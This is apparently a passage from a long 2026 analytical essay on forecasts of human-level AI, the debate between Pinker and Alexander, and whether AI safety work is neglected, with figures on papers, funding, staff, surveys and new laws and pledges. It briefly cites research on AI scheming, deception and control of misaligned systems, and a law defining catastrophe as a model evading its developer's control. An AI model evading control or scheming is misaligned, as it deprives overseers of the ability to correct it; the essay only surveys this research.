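| AI Impacts, 2023 (jobs) | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116, on the same condition |

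A chatbot could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition but fail the harder Metaculus question, which requires a robot. A system could also pass every test on the Metaculus list and still be a mediocre accountant. The two forecast dates are therefore not much use for checking each other.

The first row gives a most likely year and the others give medians, the dates by which the forecasters think the chance reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance, 2028 12%, 2029 10%, 2030 8% and 2031 6%, with smaller chances for each later year. Her most likely year is 2027, but she wouldn't be very surprised if the event didn't happen then. Her median is 2031, when the total passes 50%.

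The 2050 date in the fourth row assumes that, before 2100, most of the panel's members will agree that AGI exists. The panel's median probability for that was 80%, and half of that 80% falls by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and it reaches 50% only after that.

The dates in the last two rows are nearly 70 years apart, even though they come from the same survey and the achievements sound almost identical. A machine that does every task better than a person would seem able to do every job. AI Impacts' previous survey, a year earlier, put the first of these dates at 2060, so the estimate moved 13 years between surveys. These researchers know how neural networks work, but they don't seem to have stable opinions about when human-level AI will arrive.

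The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. That is a reason to take the early dates seriously, though experts who underestimate test scores may still be right that work in offices and laboratories is harder for AI than tests.

### LeCun and Marcus

LeCun accepts that machines will one day match human intelligence, but calls language models "not a viable path" to it, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). In one argument, he estimates that by the age of four, a child has taken in through her eyes roughly as many bytes as the largest language models get from nearly all the text on the internet. She has learned how objects fall and break, which few people write down. One objection is that people blind from birth grow up just as intelligent. Developers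 also train current models on images and video, so the argument applies less to them than to models from a few years ago.

He has also argued that errors build up. If a model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each step and can't recover, it completes *n* steps correctly with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error, it would finish 100 steps only 37% of the time. But agents now run the code they write, see when it fails and try again. If an agent corrected nine errors in ten, its effective error rate would be 0.1% and it would finish 90% of the time. METR's results look more like the second case, at least where the agent can check its work.

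Even if LeCun is right about language models, human-level AI could still be close. He left Meta to work on a different design, and one good idea could bring it sooner. His position implies that today's trends are a poor guide to when it will arrive, so the date is more uncertain and could be earlier or later than they suggest.

The psychologist Gary Marcus has complained for years that neural networks are unreliable, and in September 2026 he disputed that Astra is AGI. METR's formula shows how an agent can have a long horizon and still be unreliable. If an agent's 50% horizon is 16 hours and *b* is set to 1 for illustration, it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 4 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of under 10 minutes. An employer who needs work done properly will care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% horizon. People also need to step in on many of OpenAI's research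 tasks, which further supports Marcus.

His individual examples have held up less well. He once showed that early GPT models could not count the trophies on a table if someone puts down two and then adds one, but later models could. Unreliability is also less reassuring when the concern is danger, since an agent trying to break into a computer can fail many times and needs to succeed only once.

### Pinker and Alexander

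On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, comparing himself to a duellist who fires into the ground. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) explained that such debates reward put-downs and cater to whoever attends, and he set out his arguments in writing instead. Alexander soon replied with his own open letter, and in late November Pinker published an essay that takes most of an hour to read.

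The argument that intelligence is not a single quantity bears on how close today's systems are to human-level AI. Alexander's short reply was that GPT-6 is plainly cleverer than GPT-3. In his longer reply, he points out that people's scores on different mental tests are correlated, which is the basis of IQ, and says that psychologists have found similar patterns in rats and non-human primates. He also cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the differences between AI models' scores, on subjects ranging from grammar to software engineering.

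He adds a mock proof, published by other researchers in 2017, that machines can never be larger than people. In the proof, "larger" is meaningless because size has many dimensions, and a snake, for example, is long but not tall. Yet a cruise ship is larger than a person. In the same way, a machine that was better than people at every mental task would be more intelligent, whether or not intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

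This refutes the claim that machines cannot surpass people because intelligence has many parts, but it doesn't show how soon they will. A common factor in test scores shows that models good at one test tend to be good at others, but it doesn't measure their ability to do work that no test covers. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* notes that the psychologist Edwin Boring admitted the problem in 1923, when he wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test." The essay also objects to forecasts that rank GPT-2 as a preschooler and GPT-4 as a clever teenager, then extrapolate from there. Without a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of intelligence, nobody can say how many steps remain. Pinker's objection is much stronger against predictions of when machines will surpass people than against the claim that they can.

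Alexander replies that at each stage since 2019, Pinker doubted that models would get much better. In 2023, for example, Pinker wrote that he doubted the technology would "improve exponentially". When the two argued about this in 2022, Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities, according to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. Pinker now admits that he underestimated language models, as reported in IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese article on his letter. Alexander grants that improvement must level off eventually, but sees no good argument for putting the ceiling at any particular point. That is fair, though he also cannot rule out a ceiling that leaves machines short of people at some important kinds of work.

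In his November essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) observes that 2027, the scenario's year, was only about six weeks away. This counts against the scenario less than it seems to, because in the passage he quotes, AI kills people in mid-2030, and 2027 was the most likely year for the arrival of the machines that make this possible. If AI has not taken over AI research by the end of 2027, the scenario will have been wrong about timing, but its authors' later medians could still be right.

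Pinker has a stronger case against Alexander's estimates of the chance of human extinction, which have ranged from one in five to one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire on both men, quotes Pinker calling such numbers "moods with decimal points". Carlsmith said much the same of his own estimate.

The two men are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants independent oversight and human control. He thinks talk of doom hinders efforts to address these risks. Alexander would go further and slow AI development by international agreement, which makes more sense the closer one thinks human-level AI is.

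### What to watch for

*Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* records an email exchange with the writer Richard Hanania, who has argued that intelligence brings diminishing returns. If he is right, models' test scores could keep rising while the useful work they do levels off. Sceptics would have a stronger case if agents kept passing tests but still needed people to step in on half their longer tasks, or if progress continued in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but stalled elsewhere.

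Slower growth in time horizons would support later dates for human-level AI only if the slowdown were large. *METR Time Horizons* already predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. Even so, its author's median estimate for AGI is about three years away. Early dates would be much harder to defend if time horizons stopped growing while spending still rose.

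The most persuasive evidence that today's systems are close to human level would be a repeat of Kirgis and colleagues' experiment in which the original authors accepted the agents' work, preferably across dozens of papers and several sciences. A high score on a new test on the day it is released, using a neutral harness, would also count. So would success at dull tasks that Ng said in 2025 he would not trust a model to do alone, such as screening job applications.

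Spectacular announcements are weaker evidence of human-level AI than sustained, independent work would be. In late 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic said he believed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in the field. Soon afterwards Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, declared that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, which noted that nobody had verified the proof. If the proof holds up, it will be an extraordinary achievement, but by a person and a machine working together on a problem with a checkable answer. It would be better evidence of human-level AI if an agent ran an ordinary biology laboratory for a year, chose its own experiments and produced results that other biologists could use.

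## Is the risk of human-level AI in fact neglected?

Bengio considers the risk neglected, but Silva (2026) argues almost the opposite in *Whose Safety?*, that concern about catastrophe now dominates AI policy and overshadows harm to people alive today, especially Black people. Both can find supporting figures, because research, money, public attention and law have grown at very different rates, and "AI safety" means something different in nearly every count of them.

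### Research papers

Silva used AI models to classify 69,290 papers, accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, from their titles and abstracts. In 2020, 34 of the papers, or 0.5%, were mainly about AI safety. In 2025, 1,282 were, or 6.4%, slightly more than the 1,213 on AI ethics. By a similar definition, safety's share was about 8% in 2026 at ICLR and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences.

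Silva defines safety as work on aligning or interpreting highly capable systems, or on securing them against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Papers on bias and privacy count as ethics. Many of the safety papers are only loosely connected to the risks of human-level AI. About 35% are on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Another 19% are on red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and 18% are on alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers from all six years are mainly about the subjects central to arguments about catastrophe. Of these, 14 are on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling systems that might be misaligned, and one on biological risks.

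Twenty-eight is too low a count of the work that bears on human-level AI. Another 113 papers deal with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. Interpretability research might also expose a system that hides its aims. Researchers publish much of their work on control and scheming in company reports and online posts, which Silva did not count. But the full 2,182 is much too high, since a paper on tricking a chatbot into giving rude answers can count as red-teaming. No one can get an exact number from abstracts, because the same experiment may help a company sell its current chatbot and help researchers understand later systems.

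The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, used a much broader definition and still found a smaller share. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that researchers published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The share is probably smaller because ETO compared these articles with all AI research, not just work at leading conferences. According to ETO's newer count, *AI safety*, China's output rose 365% between 2019 and 2024 and America's rose 66%, though American organisations still produced more over the whole period. Neither count separates work on human-level AI from other safety research.

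The field's vocabulary and focus have also changed. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025 and that its American counterpart also dropped the word "safety". It also reports that foundations and strategy made up 67% of the field's notable events between 2005 and 2013 but only 6% between 2024 and 2026, as researchers turned to experiments on existing models. Most people in the field would say they finally have something to test, though someone who remembers the older field might think it has abandoned human-level AI.

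Published papers make safety look like a larger part of AI companies' work than it is. As a commenter notes under *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, the leading companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable.

### Money and staff

Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025) is the largest funder of AI safety. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation.

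The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the small grant-making platform Manifund updates regularly, lists 13 funders. Their giving adds up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough, because some funders give to one another and several of the 2026 figures are only targets. The totals also include much funding for work that has little to do with human-level AI. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million covers the safety of models, but also defences against biological and computer attacks and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of the grants it had described in June.

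These totals leave out most public money and the companies' own budgets. Manifund mentions a British alignment fund of more than £27 million, partly funded by companies, and an American government programme that offers universities about $1.5 million per award. Nvidia has promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years. The leading AI companies don't routinely publish their safety spending, so outsiders can't add it to the total.

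The number of people working on AI safety is also hard to estimate. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on related work such as policy and campaigning, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It lists organisations and estimates how many of their staff worked on safety. The count misses academics whose departments don't use the label. It also includes 15 people at the AI Now Institute, best known for its work on present harms, and 25 at a Cambridge centre where, according to a member of staff, perhaps a quarter of the work is relevant.

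The list has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These numbers are guesses from public information, and they look low. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made her own rough estimate for Bloomberg, that the people trying to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Even if both estimates are several times too low, the companies employ far more people to make models more capable and to sell them than to make them safe.

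Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter of 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects, up from $410 billion in 2025. The charitable money for AI safety comes to about 0.25% of that spending, up from about 0.14% the year before. Safety funding has therefore been catching up slightly with spending by the largest investors in AI, although Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, which is a little faster than the charitable total.

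### Why a small share proves little

The gap between spending on AI and spending on alignment doesn't show whether the risk is neglected. A property developer spends far more on concrete than on fire-safety design, whether or not the building is safe. Much of the $725 billion pays for chips and electricity that serve ordinary customers. Alignment researchers need some computing too, but nobody thinks their field should cost as much as the data centres.

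The better test of neglect is how much good the next dollar would do. Suppose malaria prevention saves a life for every $5,000 spent, roughly what the charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated for its best charities. A billion dollars would then save 200,000 lives. Suppose also that each billion spent on AI safety removes a tenth as much of the risk as the billion before it, because researchers pursue the most promising ideas first. The table uses made-up rates of progress and a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive.

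| Money spent on AI safety | Share of the original risk it removes | Expected lives saved if the risk is 5% | Expected lives saved if the risk is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First billion dollars | 1 in 100 | 4 million | 400,000 |
| Second billion | 1 in 1,000 | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| Third billion | 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 |

A donor who puts the risk at 5% should pay for $2 billion of research before switching to malaria, and one who puts it at 0.5% should switch after $1 billion. Spending on the research is expected to be $1.85 billion in 2026, so even if both donors accept that figure, the first would consider the research neglected and the second would not. Spending on data centres would affect whether the research is neglected only if it raised the risk or left researchers less time.

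Nobody knows the real figures for the second column. Coefficient Giving's experience is some indirect evidence that there are still useful things to fund. It reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its main constraint is its own shortage of staff. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A funder that believes in its own programme will naturally find promising projects, and giving money away faster makes mistakes more likely. Still, a shortage of people suggests that a larger budget alone would not quickly produce much more research.

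Funding also bears on the second half of premise 4, that too little work is done *because* effort goes to applications. Coefficient Giving says its grants increasingly pay for more computing and for salaries high enough to compete for the best researchers. Commercial demand for AI makes both more expensive, so practical uses hold back safety work fairly directly. But the technology industry has also supplied much of the money for that work. Coefficient Giving's main donors owe their fortune largely to Facebook, which Dustin Moskovitz co-founded, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. Without commercial neural networks, alignment researchers would have had less competition for staff but probably far smaller budgets.

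### What AI researchers think the risk deserves

The 2,778 researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 also gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, but the gap still suggests that many had no settled estimate. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave a figure of at least 10%.

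About 70% of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed said that society should give AI safety research more priority than it had at the time. This is the closest the field has come to voting on whether it neglects the risk. But AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI instead of making it more capable. Its examples included measuring bias, so a researcher worried about biased hospital software but not about human-level AI could have answered "much more".

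AI Impacts also asked a narrower question, about the importance of the alignment problem, which it described using a passage by Russell about systems that pursue the wrong objective. More than half of respondents called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, perhaps because many thought it was harder. Together, the answers are much stronger evidence that AI safety in general gets too little work than that alignment does.

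The survey is also three years old. The 70% wanted safety research to get more priority than it had in 2023, when 1.5% of the papers in Silva's count were about safety. That share had more than quadrupled by 2025. Some of those researchers might now be satisfied, while others might want even more because AI has advanced so quickly.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a more recent survey of 272 experts, found a mean estimate of 21.5% for the chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause catastrophic harm by 2030, compared with 12.8% for false or misleading information. The first category includes criminal misuse and ordinary malfunctions as well as misaligned systems, so it doesn't isolate loss of control either. The experts evidently think catastrophe deserves attention, but their answers don't show how much of that attention should go to human-level AI.

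### Worrying about two things at once

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument's prediction about public attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

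Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants at random into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the fourth read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

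The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the average ratings. A dash means that the experiment did not use that measure.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, from 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
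| Impact of immediate harm, from 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harm, the figures in the other rows would be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they also applied a stricter test that corrects for this. Under that test, the drop of 0.42 narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. It also did not recur in a larger experiment in June, where every participant rated every risk. The increases of 0.12, 0.36 and 0.07 could be due to chance too. In June, people in all the groups still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

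This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, listing funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions it leaves open. A participant can raise every rating at once, but a legislator with time for one AI bill has to leave something out. Legislators also hear from lobbyists for years, while the participants read five headlines once. Hoes herself concluded cautiously in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

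The historical record for institutions is only rough, and the best place to start is 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement put existential risk on front pages. That August, the Ford Foundation gave new grants to two of the best-known organisations working on present harms, $1.33 million over three years to Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million over two years to Gebru's DAIR. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Google searches for most of the leading critics and their organisations rose or held steady.

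Some evidence from 2023 points the other way. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four discussions about risks were related to existential risk. Searches about copyright and AI also tended to be slightly lower when searches about existential risk were high, after a simple statistical model adjusted for general interest in AI. Such models can't separate the causes very well, because ChatGPT was increasing interest in nearly every AI topic. Grants also take months to arrange, so those from August 2023 may reflect decisions made before the alarm.

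Interest in present harms seems unlikely to have collapsed suddenly, but it may have declined slowly relative to interest in safety. In Silva's count, papers on AI ethics rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. Papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69. But at the general machine-learning and language conferences, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025, while safety reached 6.4%. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because papers on bias were classified as ethics, and so also checked the vocabulary of 254 papers on race. Only three described the harm in terms of safety, though some of the others found that filters meant to make chatbots safer worked badly for speakers of African American English.

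Funding shows a similar pattern. In 2025 a group of American foundations promised $500 million over five years for AI that serves people and communities. This was more than the 2023 pledge but only about $100 million a year, while funding for AI safety rose towards $2 billion. Häggström's imaginary newspaper likewise has more articles on present harms, but they fill a smaller share of the page. This does not show that talk of extinction caused the smaller share. Probably the biggest single setback for American policy on present harms was President Trump's decision to revoke Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which was not motivated by fear of superintelligence.

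The public has shown little sustained interest in the risk of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings about it have not led to lasting mobilisation, and that people respond more to threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote this before Coxon's resignation, but their account is consistent with the Gallup polls that Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

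### Promises and duties in 2026

Most laws about AI do not concern human-level AI. Stanford University's AI Index counted 131 AI-related laws that American states passed in 2024, up from 49 in 2023, and many dealt with matters such as deepfakes. Only a handful of laws worldwide target catastrophes from the most capable models. California's, which took effect in January 2026, comes unusually close to addressing the risk of human-level AI specifically, because its definition of catastrophe includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's provides for audits. In Europe, the code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act requires them to assess four risks, including loss of control.

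Companies had been weakening their voluntary promises before the autumn. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic received the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's latest assessment of AI companies, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns on existential risk and may grade harshly. It also counts companies' growing military work as a present harm, so its grades do not measure only preparation for human-level AI.

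The tone changed in September, when Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it promised to do so. According to ANI, Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and made the same promise about evaluators, while Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right". On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement by the companies to police themselves.

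| Measure | What it asks of companies | Legal penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposal | Admit outside evaluators, and coordinate the pace of development | None |
| White House accord | Have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |
| California's law | Publish a safety plan and report the most serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| European Union's AI Act | Assess and reduce the gravest risks of the most capable models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

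Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. In October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". This gives the subject an official with some standing, though Trump had vowed on the day he signed the accord never to "stifle" AI. The older laws in the table bind companies more tightly, but they mostly require a company to have a plan and follow it, and none limits how capable a model may become.

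Promises can still lead to action. OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and others in November, about two months after Altman accepted the idea of inside evaluators. The company also paused some of its work that year, though it set the terms itself. The leading companies have not yet agreed on a common pace, which was Amodei's second step, and Zuckerberg suggested within days that the industry did not need one.

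Resources are easier to check than intentions, at least when a company gives a number. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. It broke up the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received close to that amount. The reported terms of the White House accord cover controls and oversight but include no comparable promise of staff, money or computing power.
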